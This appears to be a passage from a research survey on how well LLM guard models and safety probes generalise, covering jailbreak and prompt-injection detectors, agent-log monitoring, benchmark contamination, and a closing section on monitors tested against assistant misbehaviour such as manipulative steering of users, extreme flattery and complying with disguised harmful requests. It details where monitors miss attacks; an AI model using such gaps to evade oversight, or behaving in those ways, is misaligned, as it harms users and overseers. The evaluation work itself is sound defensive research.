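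Fomin also measured the overlap directly. About 9.2% of the length of the probe's weight vector lies within those 16 directions, compared with 0.4% for 16 random ones. The two kinds of information therefore partly overlap, although this does not prove that the overlap causes the failures. Some overlap is unavoidable because Mosscap differs from Enron both in its formatting and in containing attacks, so a method that erases every difference between them also erases information about attacks.

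### Probes trained on one harmful dataset

Fomin's probes had many datasets to learn from. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained theirs on two at a time: the harmless instructions in Alpaca, and the harmful prompts in either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They did this with seven language models. Accuracy on unseen prompts from the same two datasets was at least 98.8% in every case. Results on other datasets were far worse, as these four probes show:

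| Language model and harmful training set | Harmless Dolly prompts wrongly flagged | HarmBench prompts caught | AdvBench prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, BeaverTailsEval | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B, BeaverTailsEval | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B, ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

Fomin's probes on the same Llama model, also trained without the dataset under test, caught 42.8% of HarmBench and 90.8% of AdvBench while flagging only 0.4% of Dolly. The comparison is rough, because the two studies used different kinds of classifier and Fomin's AdvBench probe had HarmBench in its training data. But it suggests that more varied training data improves results on unfamiliar prompts, both harmful and harmless, since the probes with near-zero figures were trained on data with very little variety.

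Those figures are probably due to Alpaca consisting of instructions and ForbiddenQuestions of questions. A probe trained on this pair can score well by treating questions as harmful and instructions as harmless. AdvBench consists largely of instructions, so such a probe would label most of it harmless.

Wang and colleagues ran several experiments to find out what their probes had learned. In one, they replaced the probe with naive Bayes, a simple method that only counts words and short word sequences. It estimates how much more common each word is in harmful prompts than in harmless ones, and adds up the evidence:

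score = log [P(harmful) / P(harmless)] + Σ log [P(word | harmful) / P(word | harmless)]

Its accuracy on test prompts from the training datasets ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%. A method that ignores word order beyond short phrases can therefore nearly match the probes. This is good evidence that the test is too easy to show whether a classifier understands harm, but weaker evidence about how the probes work, since two classifiers can reach the same accuracy in different ways.

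In another experiment, GPT-4o rewrote each harmful prompt to be harmless while keeping its form. For example, a request for instructions to make a bomb became a request for instructions to make bread. The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of the rewritten prompts. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions to change their form too, accuracy recovered to between 82.7% and 100%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned the typical phrasing of harmful prompts and certain alarming words. Consistent with this, the probes flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which include questions such as how to kill a Python process.

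The first half of this experiment is more convincing than the second. Flagging a request for bread recipes is a clear error, and the obvious cause is the sentence form that the request shares with the training prompts. The recovery after paraphrasing is harder to interpret, because these probes also failed to flag most harmful prompts that were unfamiliar. A probe that lets through anything unlike its harmful training data would score well on harmless paraphrases even if it couldn't tell them from harmful ones. The experiment lacks a control in which harmful prompts are paraphrased in the same way.

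The probes' training data also contained no examples that would teach them to distinguish harmful prompts from safe ones with the same form, because every prompt with the typical harmful form was harmful. Adding some of the rewritten prompts to the training data, labelled "safe", would show whether the probes can learn this distinction from the activations.

### How much a better threshold could recover

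A classifier that ranks inputs well can still perform poorly at a fixed threshold, as some of the detectors in the previous section did. Wang and colleagues' figures can be partly checked for this problem. In nine of their 14 combinations of language model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of the harmful HarmBench prompts. If harmful prompts generally scored higher, an overly high threshold alone would not produce this pattern.

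The last row of the table above is the clearest case. The probe flagged 10.2% of Dolly and nothing in HarmBench, so every HarmBench prompt scored lower than the flagged Dolly prompts. Any threshold low enough to catch a single HarmBench prompt would wrongly flag at least 10.2% of Dolly, which makes the probe unusable where false alarms have to be rare. The AUC could still be as high as about 0.90, if all the HarmBench prompts scored just above the other 89.8% of Dolly.

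For Fomin's probes, the threshold explains more. The threshold that gave the best F1 score ranged from 0.01 on some left-out datasets to 0.73 on another. Across all datasets together, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.01 raised F1 from 0.793 to 0.848. Part of this gain may be illusory. The largest gain, 17 points, was on BIPIA, a set of injected instructions. Because 95.3% of BIPIA prompts are malicious, a classifier that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of 0.976. The AUC on BIPIA was only 0.655.

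Comparing recall at a fixed false positive rate is more useful. The table shows the recall of Fomin's Llama probe on datasets left out of its training, as the allowed false positive rate rises.

| False positive rate on harmless datasets | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Injections hidden in other material |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% |
| 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% |
| 6.8% | 69.7% | 71.2% | 66.7% |

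Lowering the threshold recovers many jailbreaks, but it also makes the probe flag more harmless prompts. Even when it wrongly flags one harmless prompt in fifteen, the probe still misses about three in ten malicious ones.

The lower AUC on left-out datasets may reflect differences in scale between probes rather than worse ranking, because Fomin pooled the scores of 17 probes, each tested on its own left-out dataset, before computing it. Suppose one probe gives the unsafe prompt in its dataset a score of 0.4 and the safe one 0.2, while another gives 0.9 and 0.6. Each probe ranks its own pair perfectly, but in the pooled data the unsafe prompt at 0.4 scores below the safe prompt at 0.6, so the AUC is 0.75. Pooling is hard to avoid because a dataset like AdvBench has no safe prompts to compare with the unsafe ones.

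Such differences cannot be the full explanation. The autoencoder classifier's average of 0.867 came from AUCs that were each computed within a single dataset using a single probe. So the ranking itself is imperfect on unfamiliar data, and misplaced thresholds add to the misses. Fomin's results don't show exactly how much each problem contributes.

### Leaving out a topic

Removing a topic from the training data can do much less damage. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) describe LEG, a small classifier that labels a prompt and marks the words that make it unsafe. They trained one version on WildGuardMix, a collection of safe and unsafe prompts that sorts the unsafe ones by topic, and another on the same data without four randomly chosen topics. They then tested both versions on those four topics.

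| Topic | F1 when trained on all topics | F1 when trained without the four |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 87.3% | 62.2% |
| False or misleading information | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Fraud and other illegal activities | 89.9% | 88.9% |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7% | 100.0% |

Both columns use the same test prompts, but the training set without the topics was smaller, which makes the three steady scores more impressive. LEG evidently learned enough from other kinds of harm to handle these topics.

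F1 understates the loss on copyright. If a test set contains only unsafe prompts, as the topic labels suggest, there can be no false alarms, and F1 depends on recall R alone:

F1 = 2R / (1 + R), so R = F1 / (2 − F1)

When copyright was left out of LEG's training data, its recall on copyright prompts fell from about 77% to 45%. The smallest test set that fits both scores has 31 prompts, of which LEG would have caught 24 before the change and 14 after. Ten more misses out of 31 are unlikely to be chance, but the true loss could be much smaller or larger than 32 points.

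Copyright may be difficult for a classifier because the harm depends on facts outside the wording of the request. A request for the full text of a song is harmless if the song is a century old but a violation if it came out last year. Threats of violence use more distinctive words, which a model pretrained on ordinary text already associates with harm.

A simpler possible explanation for the steady score on misleading information is that Islam and Surdeanu left in another WildGuardMix topic, "causing material harm by disseminating misinformation". Removing a topic by its label removes only the prompts filed under it, so similar prompts may remain under a different label.

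Leaving out a topic changes less than leaving out a whole dataset, which may explain why the losses here are smaller than in the dataset experiments. When Islam and Surdeanu took out violence, the remaining training prompts still came from WildGuardMix and had the same sources, formatting and labelling rules as the test prompts. Leaving out a whole dataset changes all of these at once. Fomin's results also suggest that topic matters less than the other differences. Results on left-out datasets with the same type of attack differed by as much as 48 points for harmful requests, 36 for injections and 23 for jailbreaks. A classifier may therefore do well in a test that leaves out only topics, but badly on another team's prompts about the same topics.

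### The same harm in another format

Most guard models are trained on prompts and replies, not on the logs of agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. Pham and colleagues tested several guard models on agent logs from the ATBench benchmark. They also tested them on PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench, where the input includes a written policy and the classifier must judge whether someone broke it. The table gives the F1 scores.

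| Guard model | Trained mainly on | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | Prompts and replies | 9.8% | 4.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Prompts and replies | 7.3% | 59.5% | 13.2% |
| AgentDoG-4B | Agent logs | 71.1% | 60.6% | 65.9% |
| PolicyGuard-4B | Policy violations | 7.1% | 87.6% | 72.0% |
| UniGuard-0.6B | Five formats | 66.4% | 64.8% | 74.9% |

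Qwen3Guard-0.6B had F1 scores between 65.5% and 86.0% on eight ordinary tests with prompts or replies, but only 9.8% on agent logs. If half the logs are unsafe, it caught at most about one unsafe log in ten. PolicyGuard-4B, the best model on its own benchmark, did no better on ATBench.

The higher scores also need careful interpretation. If a share p of the inputs is unsafe, a classifier that flags everything has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), which is 66.7% when p is one half. So an F1 in the sixties could come from a fairly good classifier or from one that flags nearly everything. Reporting recall and the false positive rate separately would distinguish the two.

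The models were also badly overconfident. Expected calibration error measures this by grouping predictions by the classifier's stated confidence and comparing the average confidence in each group with the share of correct predictions:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in group b and n is the total. If a classifier is 95% confident in every prediction but right only half the time, the error is 45 points. For Qwen3Guard-0.6B, the error was at most 9.3 points on prompts and replies, and between 39.5 and 49.2 on the new formats. A monitor that sends only uncertain cases to a stronger model or a person would miss many of the mistakes on the new formats, because the classifier was confident in them.

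Pham and colleagues built UniGuard to reduce such failures. They took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and had a language model rewrite them so that each case could appear as a prompt, a reply, a conversation, an agent's log and a log of several agents working together. They then trained Qwen3Guard-0.6B further on this data with additional objectives, including one that gives different versions of the same case similar internal representations. Ordinary training on the rewritten cases raised F1 on ATBench from 9.8% to 46.7%. Adding the objectives raised it to 66.4%, and scores on the familiar formats changed by only about one point.

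This shows that examples in the right format help a great deal, but it doesn't test a wholly unfamiliar format, because UniGuard had seen agent logs in training. ATBench differed from those logs mainly in how it records tool use. When Pham and colleagues removed one format at a time from the training data, removing the single-agent and multi-agent logs hurt performance most. They make no claim about new tools, policies or areas of harm.

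The benchmarks also don't isolate format as the cause of the collapse, because ATBench contains failures that rarely arise in a single prompt, such as an agent taking a dangerous step after several sensible ones. A cleaner test would put the same cases into every format and compare recall case by case. The five-format dataset would make this possible for any guard model.

Some classifiers cannot accept a new input format. Fomin could not run Llama Guard 3 or Prompt Guard 2, another classifier from Meta, on InjecAgent because neither can represent the definitions of the tools an agent can use. Retraining on different examples would not be enough, since the input format would have to change.

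### From short inputs to long ones

The averaging probe described at the start can miss a short harmful passage in a long document even if it recognises every harmful token. Suppose each harmful token contributes 4 to the sum and every other token contributes −2. A message of 40 tokens, half of them harmful, has an average of 1 and a score of 0.73. The same 20 harmful tokens in a document of 10,000 tokens give an average of −1.988 and a score of 0.1205, barely above the 0.1192 for a document with no harmful tokens.

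If h of a document's n tokens are harmful and each contributes g more than an ordinary token, the harmful passage raises the average by gh/n, which is 0.012 here. A lower threshold for long documents could detect this increase only if the averages of harmless long documents vary by less than 0.012. They will usually vary by more, because real documents differ in subject and style.

An alternative is to score a document in pieces and keep the highest score. Fomin did this for Prompt Guard 2, with pieces of 512 tokens. A short attack then stands out within its own piece, but false alarms accumulate. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, and errors on different pieces are independent, it flags a harmless document of k pieces with probability

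1 − 0.99ᵏ

A 10,000-token document has 20 pieces, so the rate is 18%. A threshold chosen on short messages is therefore too low for long documents under this method and too high under averaging.

Developers can include long documents in training, but this takes a lot of memory and computing power. Kramár and colleagues could not load all the activations for their long training examples into memory at once, so they spread short and long examples over many small batches. Their long test set did not fit on a single node of Google's AI chips either, so they divided the evaluation among many ordinary processors. Developers therefore have a strong reason to train on short inputs and hope that the classifier also works on long ones, which makes a separate test on long inputs more important.

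### What "out-of-domain" leaves unsaid

Papers on guard models commonly label each test set "in-domain" if the model trained on the dataset of that name and "out-of-domain" if it did not. Islam and Surdeanu do this for LEG. So do Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, which describes LR-Guard, a guard model built on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Both papers train a separate classifier on each of three datasets and test it on all three, with these F1 scores:

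| Test set | Classifier | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS 2.0 | LEG large | 87.5% | 81.6% (WildGuardMix), 78.0% (ToxicChat) |
| AEGIS 2.0 | LR-Guard | 88.0% | 82.3% (WildGuardMix), 79.4% (ToxicChat) |
| WildGuardMix | LEG large | 87.7% | 79.0% (AEGIS 2.0), 67.5% (ToxicChat) |
| WildGuardMix | LR-Guard | 88.9% | 82.9% (AEGIS 2.0), 73.8% (ToxicChat) |
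| ToxicChat | LEG large | 78.6% | 70.0% (AEGIS 2.0), 61.7% (WildGuardMix) |
| ToxicChat | LR-Guard | 83.7% | 70.4% (AEGIS 2.0), 69.3% (WildGuardMix) |

Within each row the test prompts are the same, and training on a different dataset lowers F1 by 6 to 20 points. The label "out-of-domain" covers this whole range, but it does not explain why training on WildGuardMix prepares a classifier for AEGIS 2.0 much better than training on ToxicChat prepares one for WildGuardMix.

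Near-copies of training prompts may be part of the answer. Islam and Surdeanu compared each test prompt with every training prompt using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words two prompts share divided by the number of distinct words in either. They ignored common words such as "the". If two prompts each have ten distinct words after common words are removed, all ten must match for a similarity of 0.9 or more. In the AEGIS 2.0 test set, 10.2% of prompts had a similarity of at least 0.9 to a prompt in the WildGuardMix training data. For the other five pairings, the share was between 0% and 2.4%. Islam and Surdeanu describe the overlap as low, which is true of most prompts, but about a tenth of the AEGIS prompts were hardly "out-of-domain" for a classifier trained on WildGuardMix.

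Datasets with different names can also have a common origin. Islam and colleagues tested the LR-Guard trained on WildGuardMix on a collection of jailbreaks called WildJailbreak, and measured 96.7% recall. They call this test out-of-domain because the datasets have different names. But six of the eight researchers who made WildGuardMix also worked on WildJailbreak. If they used similar methods or sources for both, the jailbreaks may be much less novel than the term "out-of-domain" suggests, and only comparing the prompts directly could settle this. Fomin's probe, which was trained on neither dataset, was 78.6% accurate on WildJailbreak, though it is a different kind of classifier.

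Labelling rules also differ between datasets. AEGIS 2.0, WildGuardMix and ToxicChat each used their own harm categories and annotators. Some of the "errors" in the last column of the table may be prompts that the classifier labelled correctly under the rules of its training data but that the test set labels under different rules. More varied training prompts would not remove these errors. Relabelling a sample of all the errors under a single set of rules would show how many come from this difference.

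The label "out-of-domain" also doesn't show how well a training set prepares a classifier to recognize harmless inputs. XSTest, the collection of safe prompts with alarming words, is out-of-domain for all three versions of LEG large. The version trained on WildGuardMix wrongly flagged 1.6% of its safe prompts, the one trained on ToxicChat 11.2%, and the one trained on AEGIS 2.0 22.0%.

Authors could replace the label with a short description of how the test data differ from the training data in prompt source, topics, format and labelling rules, and what share of the test data are near-copies. Some of this would take almost no extra work. Islam and Surdeanu have already computed the similarities, so they could rescore LEG on the nine-tenths of AEGIS 2.0 that has no near-copy in WildGuardMix, without retraining any model.

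## Testing on later attacks and newly written prompts

Outside evaluators without access to a guard model's training data can test the model on prompts that first appeared after its release, or write new prompts themselves. They can also look for signs that the model was trained on a published test set by comparing its score on that set with its score on a similar set that was not in its training data.

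### Jailbreaks in order of appearance

Piet and colleagues tested detectors on later attacks, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries dated from February to December 2023. Most of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted exploits and voted on them. The researchers used archived copies of the site to collect 76 exploits that work with many different harmful requests and to track how their votes changed.

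For each day, the researchers drew ten jailbreaks at random. On average, half the draws favoured jailbreaks with the most votes, to imitate casual users, and the rest favoured those gaining votes fastest, to imitate people who follow the latest attacks. The researchers paired each drawn jailbreak with its own harmful request, which produced about 3,000 prompts. The other 900 came from online forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the harmless queries came from WildChat.

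Piet and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on the first month of data and then left it unchanged. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

The 5.5% miss rate is an average over old and new exploits, because popular old ones stay in the sample. Suppose the detector still misses only 0.2% of jailbreaks that use old exploits. If a fifth of the last month's jailbreaks use exploits absent from its training data, it must miss about 27% of those. If half do, it misses about 11%. Grouping the jailbreaks by when their exploit first appeared would show the detector's miss rate on new exploits.

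The dates are approximate because Piet and colleagues treated an exploit as new on the day its votes peaked, which may be weeks after someone posted it. The delay matters little for a detector they trained themselves, but an outsider who used these dates to test a commercial guard model could mistake a familiar exploit for a new one. The detector is also built on a Llama model that Meta released in 2024, so its pretraining data may include jailbreaks from every month of the dataset, and the later ones may be new only relative to the labelled data.

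### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Piet and colleagues also tried updating the detector every week without any new human labels. The current detector labels the week's prompts, and the developers add them to the training data as if the labels were correct, then train a new detector on all the data so far. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this lowered the share of jailbreaks missed over the whole dataset from about 4% to 0.3%. Retraining with correct labels for every prompt did no better.

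Retraining a detector on its own labels works when attacks change gradually. Suppose exploit B resembles exploit A, and exploit C resembles B but not A. A detector trained on A labels most prompts that use B as unsafe. After retraining on those labels, it can also catch C, which the original detector would have missed.

Retraining a detector on its own labels fails when attacks change suddenly. If 100 prompts with a new exploit arrive in one week and the detector catches 97, retraining adds 97 correct labels and three wrong ones. If it catches only 12, retraining adds 88 examples of the exploit labelled "safe", and the next detector may be even worse at catching it.

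The figure of 12 is realistic. Piet and colleagues tested the regularly retrained detector on GCG and AutoDAN, two kinds of automatically generated attack that are absent from their dataset. It caught 12% of the GCG prompts and 9% of the AutoDAN ones. They did not add these prompts to a weekly batch, so the experiment did not measure how much damage the wrong labels would do.

Another experiment suggests that retraining on wrong labels can make a detector worse. When the initial training data covered one week instead of a month, a detector that was never retrained caught 98.0% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate. Retraining the detector on its own labels lowered this to 97.5% with weekly updates and 96.7% with monthly updates, while retraining it on correct labels raised it to 99.8% on either schedule. The declines are small and come from single runs, so chance may explain them.

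For sudden changes, Piet and colleagues propose a monitor that tests what a prompt does. When a reply looks harmful, the monitor separates the suspected exploit from the request, combines it with ten known harmful requests and runs each combination through a small language model. If the replies contain at least five kinds of harm, the monitor flags the original prompt. It caught 59% of the GCG prompts and 40% of the AutoDAN prompts. Running it on all traffic would take too much computation, but it can find new exploits for people to label, and the regularly retrained detector could then learn from those labels.

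### Ten guard models on 145 new prompts

Evaluators who cannot wait for new attacks can write their own prompts. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Richard Young tested ten guard models on 145 newly written prompts and 1,300 from public collections. About half of the new prompts present a questionable request as academic research or corporate business. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate model overall, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young suggests that the model may have been trained on public test prompts but acknowledges that the gap does not prove it.

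These percentages are accuracies, so they depend on how many of the prompts are harmless. The paper's dataset table states totals of 1,445 prompts and 510 harmless ones, but its rows add up to 1,545 and 610. The stated totals are probably correct, because category sizes given elsewhere in the paper add up to them. Ten of the 510 harmless prompts are in the new set, which leaves 500 among the 1,300 public prompts.

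A guard model that allowed everything would therefore correctly classify 500 of 1,300 public prompts (38.5%) and 10 of 145 new ones (6.9%). It would show a gap of 31.6 points without having learned anything from the public prompts. Four of the nine models whose gaps the paper lists have smaller gaps than this.

Recall is a fairer basis for comparison. The paper gives each model's accuracy on all harmful prompts and on all harmless ones, which is enough to estimate its recall on each set. The estimates below assume that each model did as well on the ten new harmless prompts as on harmless prompts overall. If this assumption is wrong, recall on the new prompts could differ from these estimates by up to about seven points.

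| Guard model | Fall in accuracy, public to new | Estimated recall, public | Estimated recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 points | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 45.6 | 85% | 38% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 40.6 | 49% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 38.6 | 49% | 23% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 37.9 | 83% | 44% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 27.8 | 33% | 25% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26.2 | 22% | 19% |
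| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 9.9 | 59% | 50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 | 50% | 48% |
| Allowing everything | 31.6 | 0% | 0% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy fell by 26 points almost entirely because the new set has fewer harmless prompts. Its recall was poor on both sets. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, which Young considers the best at generalising, had similar recall on both sets but wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless prompts. Qwen3Guard's result is worse after the correction, since its recall fell by about 61 points.

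This fall is far too large to be due to chance, but contamination is only one possible cause. The new prompts are also less direct. Most of the paper's examples from JailbreakBench, one of the public collections, are open requests for something harmful, while the new prompts tend to include a plausible reason for the request. A model that had never seen either set might still do worse on the new prompts. Young also chose styles of attack that seemed likely to succeed.

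Some of the labels are debatable too. One new prompt asks which household chemicals people should never mix, and another asks a shop to accept a late return after a death in the family. The test counts a guard model as wrong for allowing prompts in these categories, but many safety policies would permit both of these prompts. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.89), which shows that they applied their rules consistently. But those rules may differ from the ones the guard models learned.

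Public prompts can also be hard to classify. Across all ten models, the error rate was 57% on a public collection of real jailbreaks from 2022 and 2023, compared with 9% to 28% on the categories in JailbreakBench. To test for contamination, an evaluator could write new prompts as direct as those in JailbreakBench, on the same topics and with the same labelling rules. If Qwen3Guard caught about nine in ten of them, its high public score would probably not be due to memorised test prompts.

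### A detector tested on a different task

In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) compared their own detector with several others, including one from the security company Protect AI. The Protect AI detector had a perfect F1 score of 1.000 on 50 prompts written by a language model, but 0.000 on JBB-Behaviors, a set of 200 requests from JailbreakBench, half of them harmful. Neves and colleagues see this as evidence that the detector had memorised public data and could not generalise.

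The more likely explanation is that Protect AI built this detector for another task. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* describes a detector of English prompt injections and says that it "does not detect jailbreak attacks". Most of the harmful requests in JBB-Behaviors are open requests for something like malware or a phishing email, with no attempt to override another instruction. The detector let such requests through, as a prompt injection detector should.

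Protect AI reports a test of how well its detector generalises to unfamiliar prompt injections, using 20,000 prompts from datasets left out of training. Compared with the original evaluation, recall fell only slightly, from 99.94% to 99.74%, but precision fell from 99.92% to 91.59%. With the reported accuracy of 95.25%, these figures imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 9% of the harmless prompts. According to Protect AI's results, then, false alarms were the detector's main problem with unfamiliar data on its intended task.

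The score of 0.000 also cannot be the detector's highest F1 across all thresholds, which is how Neves and colleagues present it. On a test set that is half harmful, a threshold low enough to flag everything would give an F1 of 0.667. The zero probably comes from a single fixed threshold, at which the detector caught none of the harmful requests and flagged 1% of the harmless ones. Its AUC was 0.600, a little better than chance.

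GuardNet's F1 on the same requests was 0.714, only slightly higher than a classifier would get by flagging every request. At the threshold used for that score, GuardNet flagged 53% of the harmless requests.

### Inferring exposure from scores

Young's comparison does not show how much of the gap comes from the new prompts being harder. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) addresses this problem in tests of general language models. It compares a model's scores on a published test and a similar reference test, and uses other models to correct for the difference in difficulty.

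The evaluator first runs a group of reference models on both tests, then fits a curve H that converts a score on the reference test into the expected score on the published one. The curve matches percentiles. A model that ranks in the middle on the reference test, for example, should score about as well as the middle model on the published test. The estimated inflation of model M's score is:

δ = S_pub(M) − H(S_ref(M))

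Here S_pub and S_ref are the model's scores on the published and reference tests. In the paper's illustration, a model that scores 60% on the reference test is expected to score 37% on the published one. It actually scores 72%, so δ is 35 points. The method then resamples both the test items and the reference models to estimate how likely such a difference would be by chance.

The reference test determines what kind of inflation the method can detect. If it contains reworded versions of the published items, a high δ suggests that the model memorised the original wording. New items made in the same way as the originals can reveal a model that recognises the old questions even when reworded. A different test of the same skill can reveal that the skill transfers poorly, but the tests also differ in other ways.

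Dekoninck and colleagues checked the method on models they had deliberately trained on test items. Using new items as the reference test, they detected 98% of these models. They had trained on only half of each test, so they could compare the estimated inflation with the actual difference in score between the halves. The estimates closely matched the actual differences (r² = 0.94).

Young's results allow a rough version of this calculation for guard models. Qwen3Guard has the median recall on new prompts among the nine models in the table above. On public prompts, its recall is 91% and the median of the other eight is about 50%, so δ is about 41 points.

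That is a large excess, but whether it counts as contamination depends on the definition. Dekoninck and colleagues define contamination by its effect, as a score that is high relative to other models and does not carry over to a similar test. Qwen3Guard's score fits this definition if the two sets measure the same skill. The result does not show that its developers trained it on the test prompts, because a model unusually good at catching direct requests could produce the same pattern.

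One of Dekoninck and colleagues' own results illustrates the problem. They used another mathematics test as the reference and estimated that the GSM8K score of Phi-2, a small model, was inflated by 36 points. They suspected that the result came from a difference in format, because GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning while the other test requires it to choose an answer immediately.

Guard models also differ in how readily they flag prompts of any kind. Two of the models with the highest recall on Young's new prompts, LlamaGuard-3-1B and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, wrongly flagged about a third of harmless prompts. A proper comparison would measure every model's recall at the same false positive rate and use more than eight reference models. If most of the reference models had also trained on the published test, the expected score would be too high and the method would underestimate the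 inflation.

Other methods check a model's token probabilities for signs of exposure to a dataset. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) describes one called CoDeC, which measures how a model's confidence changes when the evaluator adds other examples from the same dataset to the model's input. The evaluator doesn't need to know the training data but does need the token probabilities, which a company may not reveal.

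Such traces can be hard to detect. *WildTrace* (2026) tested methods that try to distinguish training examples from unseen ones after realistic large-scale post-training. Methods based on perplexity, entropy and the effect of changing text to lower case had average AUCs between 0.48 and 0.57, close to chance. The paper also found that a method can appear to work when neither group of examples was in the training data, because the two groups come from different domains. An evaluator who compares old role-play jailbreaks with new business requests could likewise mistake a difference in domain for evidence that the jailbreaks were in the training data.

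Further training may make it harder to detect that a model has trained on test questions. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) applied reinforcement learning to models that had already done so. Between steps 64 and 156, one detection method's average AUC fell from 0.575 to 0.529 and another's from 0.501 to 0.473, while a third stayed at about 0.55. All three methods were already weak at step 64, so they had little room to get worse.

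Developers can prepare a new test before releasing it so that they can later detect whether a model was trained on it. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) reworded test questions in a way that left a statistical pattern in the text, then trained language models on data containing different numbers of copies. The evidence of exposure was stronger with more copies, and it also rose with the models' scores on the test. This approach cannot help with safety test sets that are already public, and rewording a jailbreak might change whether it works.

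### How a published test set ages

A test set starts to lose its novelty once it is published, because other developers can then train their classifiers on it. Protect AI lists a copy of XSTest, the test made of safe prompts with alarming words, among its detector's training data. The list also includes one of the public jailbreak collections that Young used to test guard models. Neves and colleagues trained an experimental version of GuardNet on another of those collections.

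Training on these prompts is a reasonable way to improve a classifier, but it changes what a later score on them means. If a classifier catches 99% of the harmful prompts it has seen in training and 60% of the others, its recall on the test is 60% when none of the test prompts have leaked into its training data and 79.5% when half of them have. Scores over time would look like steady progress, although the classifier would be no better on unfamiliar prompts.

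A few copies of a test set on the web may have little effect. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, pretrained small language models on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of a set of mathematics problems. Models that saw ten copies or fewer solved hardly more problems than models that saw none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. But when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell to almost zero, so the models had memorised the solutions without learning the mathematics.

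These results may understate the danger for safety classifiers. The largest model had only 344 million parameters and had to reproduce a whole solution, while a guard model only has to memorize whether a prompt was labelled "safe" or "unsafe". Schaeffer and colleagues also found that a single copy of the test set in the training data made the solutions noticeably easier for most models to predict, even though the models could not yet reproduce them. A developer who adds a test set to labelled safety data gives it far more weight than a stray web page has in pretraining.

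Test sets can become less informative even if nobody trains on them. Developers who try many versions of a classifier and keep the one with the best public score are partly selecting for luck and quirks of that test. Dekoninck and colleagues found inflated scores in the three top-ranked models of their size on a public leaderboard with thousands of entries, and suggested this kind of selection as a possible cause.

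Keeping the test private slows this process. Young withheld the detailed attack templates, mainly to prevent misuse, but the paper prints sample prompts from six of the new categories, and developers can now train on those. An evaluator who sends private prompts to a company's online classifier also reveals them to that company, which may keep them. Secrecy also makes it harder for other researchers to check disputed labels.

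A better method is to write one large set of prompts, split it at random, publish one half and keep the other private. Variants of the same prompt should stay in the same half, so that publishing one does not reveal another. Because the halves are equally difficult on average, a classifier that later does much better on the published half has probably benefited from exposure to it. Dekoninck and colleagues used the same comparison to measure the true effect of contamination in their experiments. Young's new prompts had no matching public half.

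The comparison detects leaked prompts, but the classifier can also learn an exploit that appears in both halves. If attackers start sharing an exploit that the test uses, developers will collect examples from their own traffic and train on them, which will raise recall equally on both halves. The classifier has improved against that exploit, but the private half no longer measures how it handles a new one. Evaluators therefore need to keep adding prompts based on exploits that appeared after the classifier's latest update.

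## Testing monitors on kinds of misbehaviour absent from their training

Outside evaluators can only guess what data a commercial guard model was trained on, but researchers who train their own can choose the data. Feng and colleagues did this for MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), the benchmark used in their experiments described above, by leaving seven kinds of failure out of the training data. Their guard model detected 90.8% of unsafe conversations of a kind included in its training, while its recall on the seven excluded kinds ranged from zero to 82.7%.

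### A training set with deliberate gaps

The prompts in the labelled training data come from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations with an AI assistant. A language model was told how harmful its intent should be and then wrote a reply to each prompt. A second model scored how harmful the reply actually was, and Feng and colleagues used these scores to label the conversations safe or unsafe. They then fine-tuned a language model, Google's Gemma 2 9B in the main experiment, to predict the label.

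MOOD's rules allow monitors to be built only from a pretrained model and the MOOD training data. This excludes commercial guard models, which were probably trained on examples of the misbehaviour missing from that data, so MOOD compares ways of building a monitor rather than finished products. The table gives the guard model's recall at a threshold that flags 1% of familiar safe conversations.

| Test set | What happens in it | Conversations | Recall |
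|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe | Harmful replies like those in the training data | 784 | 90.8% |
| Controlling replies | The assistant steers users into choices that harm them | 1,499 | 82.7% |
| Extreme flattery | The assistant praises users lavishly and endorses what they believe | 2,203 | 49.9% |
| Jailbreaks | The user disguises a harmful request, for example in code, and the assistant complies | 583 | 46.3% |
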